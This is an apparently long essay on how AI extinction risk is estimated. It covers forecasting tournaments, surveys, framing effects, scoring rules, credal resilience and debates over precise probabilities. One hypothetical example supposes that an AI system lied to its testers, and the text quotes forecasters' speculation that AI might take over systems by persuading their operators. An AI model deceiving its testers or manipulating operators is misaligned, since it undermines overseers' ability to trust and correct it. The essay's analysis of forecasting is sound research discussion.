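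Collecting more answers gives a better measure of what people like the respondents think, but it doesn't correct a mistake they share.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. One of the organisers was Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting research gave rise to the term "superforecaster". Over four months the participants worked through 172 questions, alone and in teams. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

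Forecasters cannot be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. It works if thinking harder brings everyone closer to the truth, because a careful, honest estimate is then also the best guess of what others will estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has done as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, but they doubt that it works for AI extinction, where extra effort turns up little evidence. Future participants could also copy the medians from 2022.

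The answers on extinction caused by AI by 2100 were:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of each group answered below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper one. The experts' range of 0.25% to 12% therefore shows how much they disagreed with one another, and is not a margin of error around 3%. Each expert may also have been very unsure of their own answer.

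The second digit of 0.38% means little. With an even number of answers, the median is the average of the middle two, so rounder answers such as 0.25% and 0.5% can produce a median of about 0.38%.

The two groups also disagreed about extinction from any cause by 2100. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave it 6% and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the medians were 20% and 9%.

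Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the incentives to share good arguments. They suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect events to prove them wrong. The organisers had expected argument to change more minds. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, they also acknowledged a weakness in their choice of questions. If worried and unworried people expect the same results in 2030, those results can't show who is right about 2100.

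A follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 people from the two sides to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The researchers expected one of the best candidates to narrow this gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

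So part of the disagreement was about how soon things might go badly wrong. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the follow-up traced much of the rest to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. That would explain why arguments about AI persuaded so few people.

### Later surveys and panels

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest round took place in December 2024, but its results did not come out until September 2026.

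Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The article gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

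The median for the general question had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in a year, but researchers' fears may have changed much less. Many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a few of them change their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 had already given at least 10%, depending on the question. So the share who gave at least 10% rose much less than the median suggests, if it rose at all.

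The low response rate also makes the result uncertain. The 51% amounts to about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. The true share among everyone invited could be well below half if worried researchers were more likely to reply, or higher than 51% if they were less likely to. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to invite.

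Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews in 2026 with twelve people who work or have worked at leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and says they aren't representative.

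The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities for two scenarios. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the medians are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, they are 1%, 5% and 10%.

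These are conditional probabilities, so an overall figure also depends on how likely each kind of progress is. For example, someone who accepts the 2% and 10% figures, and gives the rapid scenario a 25% chance and the slow one 75%, would get 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%.

The table below lists some of these medians, including one from a summit of people who work on existential risk, where 59 attendees agreed to share their answers.

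| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 10% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
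| Expert panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The outcomes differ as much as the people do, so the table can't show whether concern rose between 2022 and 2026.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, the graduates' median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

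In a follow-up survey of the same group, the organisers asked people to give their answers in the form "1 in X". They first listed ten examples of probabilities, some very small, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median for extinction was now 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million. The earlier median for AI was 2%, or 1 in 50, which is 600,000 times higher.

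These people probably thought something like "possible but very unlikely" and turned it into whatever number looked unlikely on the scale they were given. On a scale from 0 to 100, that might be 2. After reading about lightning and presidents, it might be one in many millions. It's hard to believe that either question correctly measured a definite credence they already held.

The experiment changed both the format and the list of examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. People may answer too low after reading several tiny probabilities, or too high when given a percentage scale. A better test would pair each format with each kind of example. Even among answers in percentages, the choice of summary statistic matters a good deal. In a US survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common answer for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around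 15%.

A change of format probably affects experts and superforecasters less than the public, because they have more practice with small probabilities and many already had a view on AI risk. The effect on them could still be large. Even if it were hundreds of times weaker than it was on the public, it could make the experts' 3% a thousand times smaller, or 0.003%.

The 2023 survey provides direct evidence that question wording affects AI researchers' answers. The median probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, but it was 10% among respondents whose question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable.

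Question wording had a larger effect on their answers about dates. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but in 2023 the researchers gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as a framing effect. In December 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

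### What could a probability rest on?

Narayanan and Kapoor think better surveys wouldn't solve the main problem, because extinction from AI has no suitable reference class or trustworthy theory to base a probability on, and judgement alone won't convince a sceptic.

Anyone who uses a reference class has to choose which past cases to count. In car insurance the choice matters little, and estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer includes. Choosing is harder in politics, but Tetlock has argued that forecasters could find reference classes even for a Greek exit from the euro, which no country had ever left. They could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

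An estimate of the risk of human extinction can depend almost entirely on the choice of comparison. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a risk of around 1 in 10,000 per century. But several other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, once shared the planet with our species, and all of them disappeared after it spread. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a more capable newcomer could infer a very high risk from that. More data on mammals or early humans wouldn't show which comparison is better.

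Defenders of such forecasts can reply that reference classes may inform parts of the question, such as how governments respond to accidents with a new technology. But forecasters still have to judge how to combine those parts.

A good theory can justify a precise probability even without past cases. In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the thief is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Nobody understands how AI will develop, or how people will respond, nearly that well.

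The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the explanations that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their answers. They had hoped for quantitative models but found speculation. For example, participants suggested that AI might take over important systems by persuading the people who run them, or cool the planet because computers work better in the cold. They also suggested that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to trust these hunches more than anyone else's.

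They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Both biases are plausible, but pointing them out doesn't show how large they are. Some researchers may also be reluctant to believe that their life's work is dangerous, which could push estimates down.

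Another of their arguments is weaker. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But she should report the mean, as they correctly say in a footnote. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%, she does best by reporting 1.55%. That is her probability of the event, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated it.

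Some critics go further and argue that unprecedented events have no uniquely correct probability. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity, and another gives 1%. Both assume that each year has a 99% chance of passing without a catastrophe if the claim is true, and a 100% chance if it is false. Ten years without a catastrophe then have a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if the claim is true. After ten such years, the first person moves from 50% to 47% and the second from 1% to 0.9%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about 50.

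Two astronomers who start with different views about an approaching asteroid will soon agree, because they accept the same physics and each new observation narrows down the orbit. People who disagree about AI don't share such a theory, and they may even draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If an AI system finds thousands of security flaws, one person may see a dangerous attacker and another a tool for repairing software.

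The first main objection is that an event needn't have happened before to have a well-supported probability. A planet's inhabitants could calculate the danger from a huge meteor even if none had ever hit them. The critics accept this, because the inhabitants would know the physics. The second is that uneventful years are only a small part of the evidence. People's views about AI doom depend on their views about algorithms, economics and politics, and there is a great deal of evidence about all of these.

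The second objection seems right, though it doesn't fully answer the argument. The argument assumes that rival views predict nearly the same things until the catastrophe, but some don't. For instance, researchers can test what training does to AI systems, and people who disagree about the danger often expect different results. The critics themselves similarly propose that opponents agree in advance on what certain warning signs would mean. But the probabilities haven't converged so far, and much of a person's answer still depends on her starting point. It is therefore misleading to present 3% or 0.38% as the value the evidence supports.

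### Can anyone detect an inflated estimate?

When nobody can check the reasons behind a forecast, researchers can still measure the forecaster's accuracy with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and it rains, her Brier score is 0.2², or 0.04, and her logarithmic score is about −0.22. A perfect forecast would score 0 under either rule.

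Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' scores can't reveal a tendency to overestimate small risks, which they call "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine a forecaster F, who always gives the true probability, and a forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score, each forecaster must answer on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

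But in the thought experiment, F and G answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. Even a perfect forecaster scores badly when an event with a 90% probability doesn't happen, and this may happen to F more often than to G. F's real advantage is tiny by comparison, so detecting it takes an enormous number of questions.

Suppose instead that both answer the same questions. When the true probability is 90%, both say 90% and get the same score whatever happens, so the luck cancels out. Their scores differ only on questions where the true probability is below 1%.

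We can estimate how much this helps. Write ε for the lowest probability that G is willing to give. With the logarithmic score, F's average advantage per question is about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance that F is ahead after N questions, F's expected lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations:

N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4)

which gives N ≈ 11/ε². With ε = 0.01, that is about 110,000 questions. With the Brier score, the average advantage is about ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3, so N ≈ 8/ε², or about 80,000.

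Most of those questions are still wasted, because only one in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. Asking only about events that rare reduces the numbers by another factor of 100.

| Questions for F and G | Lowest forecast by G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 1% | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same questions | 1% | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
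| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |

The figures for shared questions are approximate because they assume that the total difference follows a normal distribution. This is only roughly true when about five of the events happen, as in the third row.

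Larger exaggerations are easier to detect, even without a perfectly accurate forecaster for comparison. Someone who gives a 3% chance to each of 200 independent events should expect about six to happen. If her probabilities are right, the chance that none happens is only 0.2%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds up forecasts in this way. It uses a 2014 report in which experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates imply about 2.75 attacks, and the upper ends about 5.4. Researchers can compare these totals with the number of attacks that occurred.

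So researchers could in principle detect inflated estimates of rare events with far fewer questions than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that this is difficult in practice. Nobody has a record of a thousand resolved questions with true probabilities below 1%, and it would be hard to know in advance which questions qualify. Many rare events also share causes, so a thousand questions might provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Distinguishing a probability of 1 in 10,000 from something smaller would require about a hundred thousand questions about extremely rare events.

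Even a forecaster with a perfect record on other questions might be unreliable about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Her record gives us very little reason to believe her, because predicting elections is so different from predicting aliens.

### Forecasts that people can check

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The forecasters, especially the superforecasters, did poorly on the questions about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

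| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in AI, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the ratios would therefore overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI better.

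Both groups gave every outcome a probability below 50%, and combining forecasts couldn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone shared. Across all the resolved questions, however, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it did no better than a simple rule that continued existing trends. This supports using medians on ordinary questions, but it gives little reason to trust them on a question where most participants may be wrong in the same way.

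The superforecasters' errors are a reason to give their 0.38% estimate less weight, to the extent that it depended on expecting slow progress. But the errors aren't evidence that fast progress will end in extinction, because someone could have predicted all four results and still thought AI quite safe.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* argued in 2023 that superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk were probably closer to the truth than experts' estimates, while admitting that there was little evidence about their records. Narayanan and Kapoor also preferred the superforecasters, insofar as they trusted either group. The resolved questions don't support that preference. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology and the experts were more so. People who did well on the resolved questions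 were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who did badly.

One way to learn more is to forecast smaller disasters, as the AIRO project of 2026 does, because these could happen soon enough and often enough to provide a record. The latest round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also asked about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If one does happen, the experts and superforecasters both give a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

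Unlike questions about mathematics competitions, this question can test whether people are good at forecasting harm from AI. But it may do little to settle the dispute about extinction. In 2022 the superforecasters thought extinction from AI far less likely than the experts did, yet in 2026 superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a slightly higher probability than experts did. If both sides expect AI to kill 50 people eventually, such an event won't show which side is right about extinction. Questions about how governments and companies respond to it might distinguish the two sides better, since some of the panel's forecasters expect early disasters to prompt protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity.

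## Single numbers, ranges and how firmly a probability is held

In January 2017, US intelligence agencies reported that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this, while the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence". These ratings didn't make clear whether the agency thought the claim was less likely to be true or just thought the evidence was thinner. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the report to show how analysts mix up probability and confidence. Probability is the chance that a statement is true, and confidence is how sound a basis the analyst thinks she has for judging that chance.

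An expert who tells a survey that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction hasn't said how confident she is in that estimate. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information would change the estimate. An estimate has high resilience if new information would hardly change it.

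Two examples from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) help to separate these. We have almost no evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet everyone should say the probability is about 50%, and nobody is likely to learn anything that would change this. Now suppose a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. We again have little evidence about whether the next object will be toothpaste, but one sensible person might say 18% and another 91%, and a glimpse into the bag could change both answers.

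A credence can also be resilient because its holder is stubborn. Neither side in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed its estimates much during four months of argument about AI, but we can infer little from that resilience about how good their evidence was.

### One more faulty lamp

Resilience is easiest to measure when the same kind of event happens many times. Suppose Ann and Ben each think that 5% of a factory's lamps are faulty. Ann's evidence is equivalent to testing 20 lamps and finding one faulty, while Ben's is equivalent to testing 1,000 and finding 50 faulty. They then test another lamp, and it is faulty. Ann's credence that the next one will be faulty rises to 2/21, about 9.5%, while Ben's rises to 51/1,001, about 5.1%.

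In the standard statistical model for such cases, Ann is 90% sure that the true fault rate is between 0.3% and 15%, while Ben is 90% sure that it is between about 4% and 6%.

Although Ann's estimate has low resilience, she shouldn't expect it to rise. If the lamp had worked, her credence would have fallen to 1/21, or about 4.8%, instead of rising to 9.5%. Before the test, she gave the lamp a 5% chance of failing and a 95% chance of working, so her expected credence after the test was 0.05 × 9.5% + 0.95 × 4.8%, or about 5%. She and Ben should accept the same bets on a single lamp, but they differ in how much they would gain from testing fifty more lamps before placing a large order.

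An AI catastrophe is only loosely like this. We have no series of similar civilisations in which to count disasters, and after an extinction nobody would be left to update the estimate. The evidence consists of experiments, arguments and smaller incidents, and there is no rule for how many "observations" a failed safety test is worth. A commenter on the EA Forum's *Credal resilience* page points out that repeatable processes are the easy case and resilience matters most for one-off events where the uncertainty comes mainly from our ignorance.

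For such events, resilience also depends on which new evidence we consider. A researcher might still say 5% after a month of reading, then revise that estimate drastically after one experiment on how training shapes an AI system's goals.

### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

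Friedman and colleagues tested whether numbers are more accurate than such phrases or just look more exact. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a category, as if the forecaster had used words instead of a number. With three equal categories, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then calculated how much the rounding raised the Brier score, which is higher for worse forecasts, on the average question.

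| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as the US Director of National Intelligence recommends | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three (low, medium and high) | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two (likely and unlikely) | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The figures for superforecasters look enormous partly because their scores were so low before rounding. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0001. Rounding her forecast to 7% makes the score about fifty times worse, though 7% was also a good forecast. The median losses are smaller, and for superforecasters they range from 1.7% with the Director's categories to 142% with two categories.

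So the numbers contained information that the words would have lost. But the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability, far fewer than the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100.

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, thinks she shouldn't round to the nearest of her 11 levels. Someone who can't reliably tell a 42% chance from a 43% one may still lean the right way slightly more often than not, and rounding discards that information. Earlier research had found no statistically significant loss of accuracy when ordinary forecasts were rounded to the nearest 10%, but Lewis replies that a small loss would be hard to detect in forecasts that weren't very accurate to begin with. Rounding errors also carry into later calculations. If someone's best guess for the chance of a famine is 12% and she rounds it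 to 10%, any estimate she gets by multiplying by that figure will be a sixth too low.

Lewis accepts that giving a bare 12% can suggest more knowledge than the speaker has. He recommends keeping the number and reporting its resilience, as in "12%, but if I spent another five hours on this I'd expect to move by 6 points". The speaker can also say how far she thinks the median superforecaster's estimate might be from 12%. He wouldn't add any of this to a casual estimate, such as telling a friend he'll be back from town in a quarter of an hour.

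### Two bets on the rain

Lewis assumes there is a best guess to report. Many philosophers think people should sometimes instead have an imprecise credence, which is a degree of belief represented by a range or set of probabilities. On their view, the right credence about the stranger's bag might be 10% to 80%, and a more intelligent person with the same evidence couldn't do better. Elga argues that no perfectly rational person has such a credence.

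He imagines offering someone two bets, one straight after the other, on whether it will rain tomorrow. She knows about both in advance, cares only about money, and learns nothing about the weather between the bets.

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees her $5. If her credence in rain is a single number p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars to her, which is positive when p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 40%. Every value of p makes at least one bet attractive, so she will never refuse both.

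If her credence is 10% to 80%, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. It seems natural to let her take or leave either bet, but that would also let her refuse both and get nothing, when accepting both would have earned her $5 for certain.

One solution is to bet according to the middle of the range, 45%. She would then pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. Elga replies that if evidence can require a price that exact, we no longer have a reason to object to exact credences. Another solution is a rule against refusing bet B after refusing bet A. Elga objects that bet B has the same possible results whether or not she was offered bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

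Elliott Thornley's policy for agents with gaps in their preferences is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. It also makes choices depend on the past, and it prevents the loss. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. That seems right, because the bettor knows about both bets from the start. She can see that refusing both is worse than accepting both whatever the weather, and rule out that one plan. She has to give up the principle that only future results matter, but she loses no money. Elga would still call her irrational, and the remaining disagreement is about whether rationality requires that principle.

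Even if Elga is right, his conclusion gives little support to any particular probability of AI catastrophe. He says that two perfectly rational people with the same evidence might be allowed different credences, provided each has a precise one. On his view, a forecaster would need an exact probability, but she couldn't claim that the evidence required that particular one.

### Evidence that doesn't settle on a number

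The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, holds that when evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, a person's belief should be represented by all the credences that the evidence doesn't exclude. On this view, anyone who chose just one would be claiming knowledge that nobody has.

A coin with an unknown bias shows why resilience may not be enough to express this. A person with precise credences will probably give heads 50%, as she would for a fair coin, and add that her estimate isn't resilient. To say exactly how tosses would change it, she needs a probability for each possible bias. If she treats every bias as equally likely, she is committed to a probability of 1 in 11 that the first ten tosses will all be heads, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a fair coin. Nothing she knows about the coin supports 1 in 11. Choosing different probabilities for the biases would commit her to some other exact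 figure.

We can test whether someone's credence is more like a number or a range by asking her whether an AI catastrophe this century is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls in 100. If she can't say, we add a red ball. If her credence were exactly 5%, she would now think drawing a red ball more likely. If she still can't say when there are 8 or 12 red balls, her credence is closer to a range, and any single figure she gave would be one she wouldn't defend over nearby figures.

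In essays from 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that we are unaware of many of our actions' possible outcomes, so any single number we gave to their long-run effects would be arbitrary. If he is right, concern for everyone's welfare may give us no reason to prefer one action over another, because each looks better on some of the permitted numbers and worse on others. A 2026 forum post that borrows the title *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* uses Elga's argument to reject this conclusion.

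A range is enough to settle a decision when all of it falls on one side of a threshold. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and would certainly prevent an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The precaution is worth buying if the risk of the accident is above 3%. Someone whose credence is 5% to 20% should buy it, but someone whose credence is 1% to 20% needs another way to decide. DiGiovanni's conclusion therefore depends on the ranges being so wide that they nearly always include the threshold.

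### Both methods on AI catastrophe

The rounding study is the best evidence for exact numbers, but its questions were very unlike those about AI risk. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer periods in their data, but they say the data can't be used to describe forecasts several years ahead. Every question also had an outcome that judges could record.

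Low probabilities, where many estimates of AI catastrophe fall, pose a further problem. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts below about 14% to 7%, superforecasters' median Brier score on those forecasts got 32% worse. For forecasters in general, the median score improved by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under the logarithmic rule, though the mean Brier score got 3.4% worse. Ordinary forecasters seem to have been too sure that unlikely events wouldn't happen. So it is doubtful that the difference between one person's 3% and another's 5% reflects anything about AI.

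Words would be worse than numbers, though, because they can hide large disagreements. One official scale calls any probability up to 14% "remote". In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, and a quarter of the AI experts gave it 12% or more. On that scale, 0.38% and 12% are both "remote", although one is about thirty times the other.

An advantage of Lewis's advice is that claims about resilience can be tested soon. We can't soon check a 5% credence that an AI catastrophe will happen by 2100, but if a forecaster says that a month of study would typically move her estimate by 3 percentage points, we can give her the month and measure the change. If a group of forecasters predicted changes of 3 points and their estimates hardly moved, they were wrong about how resilient those estimates were. However, an estimate can be resilient just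 because no obtainable evidence bears on the question, and a forecaster would need to mention that separately.

Ranges can be falsely precise too. If a single figure of 5% is arbitrary, it is hard to see why a range should start at exactly 1% and not at 0.5%. Elga notes that some philosophers would let the ends of a range be vague as well, which is more honest but gives a forecaster nothing definite to write down. A range also does not always narrow as evidence comes in. Suppose someone's credence in eventual catastrophe is 1% to 50%, and she sees evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe will happen as if it won't. Bayes' rule doubles the odds at both ends, so her range widens to about 2% to 67%.

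A listener may also not know what a range represents. "1% to 20%" could be the credences the evidence allows, the answers other experts give, or the speaker's guess about where her own estimate will be next year. A speaker can make this clear with a longer sentence, such as "About 5%, though I wouldn't call anyone between 1% and 20% unreasonable, and good experiments could easily move me by several points."

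### Made-up numbers in private

People disagree about whether to use such numbers even when nobody else will see them. In *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepts that probability theory governs all reasoning under uncertainty, but he writes that "numbers should come from numbers" and advises against turning a gut feeling into a percentage and then trusting the result. By analogy, a baseball player who tried to calculate where the ball would land would probably miss it.

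Yudkowsky's main example is a talk about the Large Hadron Collider. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety analysis was wrong, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if it was, for a combined chance of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky thought these figures made shaky reasoning look authoritative. He also thought they made it seem that another physics paper could settle the matter, when the speaker could have said of any paper that it might be mistaken. He would have preferred to debate the general rule of banning experiments whenever a safety argument might be wrong. He goes too far in saying that no paper could answer the worry, because several independent safety arguments would all have to be wrong at once. But he is right that nobody had measured either probability.

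He also admits an inconsistency. He would be more alarmed by a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. Yet he doubts that he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider won't destroy the world" and be wrong only once or so.

A commenter under the essay argued that this makes Yudkowsky's preferences circular. The commenter imagined a machine that picks one of a million such statements at random and destroys the world if it is false. Yudkowsky expects more than one of them to be false, so he should prefer the lottery to the machine. Now suppose the lottery has a million equally likely tickets, each of which leads to the same one-in-a-million draw. One ticket is replaced with the collider statement, so that the world ends on that ticket only if the statement is false. By his own account this is an improvement, and so is replacing each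 of the other tickets with one of the other statements. After a million improvements he has the machine that he thought was worse than the lottery. He had already replied in the essay that changing one of his beliefs just to make them agree would be like scribbling on one of two maps that conflict.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the other side in 2013 in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. He argued that a calculation with invented inputs can still beat intuition, because intuition is often bad at combining several considerations. For example, suppose someone with a 10% credence in an AI catastrophe reads that an AI system lied to its testers. She is shocked and feels that catastrophe is now as likely as not. Then she guesses that such a lie would be 90% likely if catastrophe is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. Her odds should rise by a factor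 of 1.5, from 1:9 to 1:6, which takes her credence to about 14%. She made up both guesses, but making them helped her notice that she thought such a lie was likely either way.

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) later defended giving probabilities for one-time events, such as AI destroying humanity this century. He argues that a probability needn't tell people how much the speaker knows, since 50% is right both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* rejected each of his five arguments and stressed that people should state their assumptions explicitly. Alexander seems right about the coins, and he and Lewis agree that information about the evidence can go in a separate sentence.

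Yudkowsky's warning applies best to the starting number. College graduates in the tournament's surveys put the risk of extinction from AI at 2% on one kind of question and 1 in 30 million on another, and a conclusion that depended on which answer they gave would be unreliable even if the arithmetic were correct. The calculation about the lying AI system depends less on the starting number. Someone who started at 1 in 30 million would move to 1 in 20 million and would still learn that the news was weak evidence. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recommended making up a number and being willing to revise it as soon as it conflicts with one's other numbers. He thought the danger was in getting attached to it.

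## How exact figures and equations affect readers

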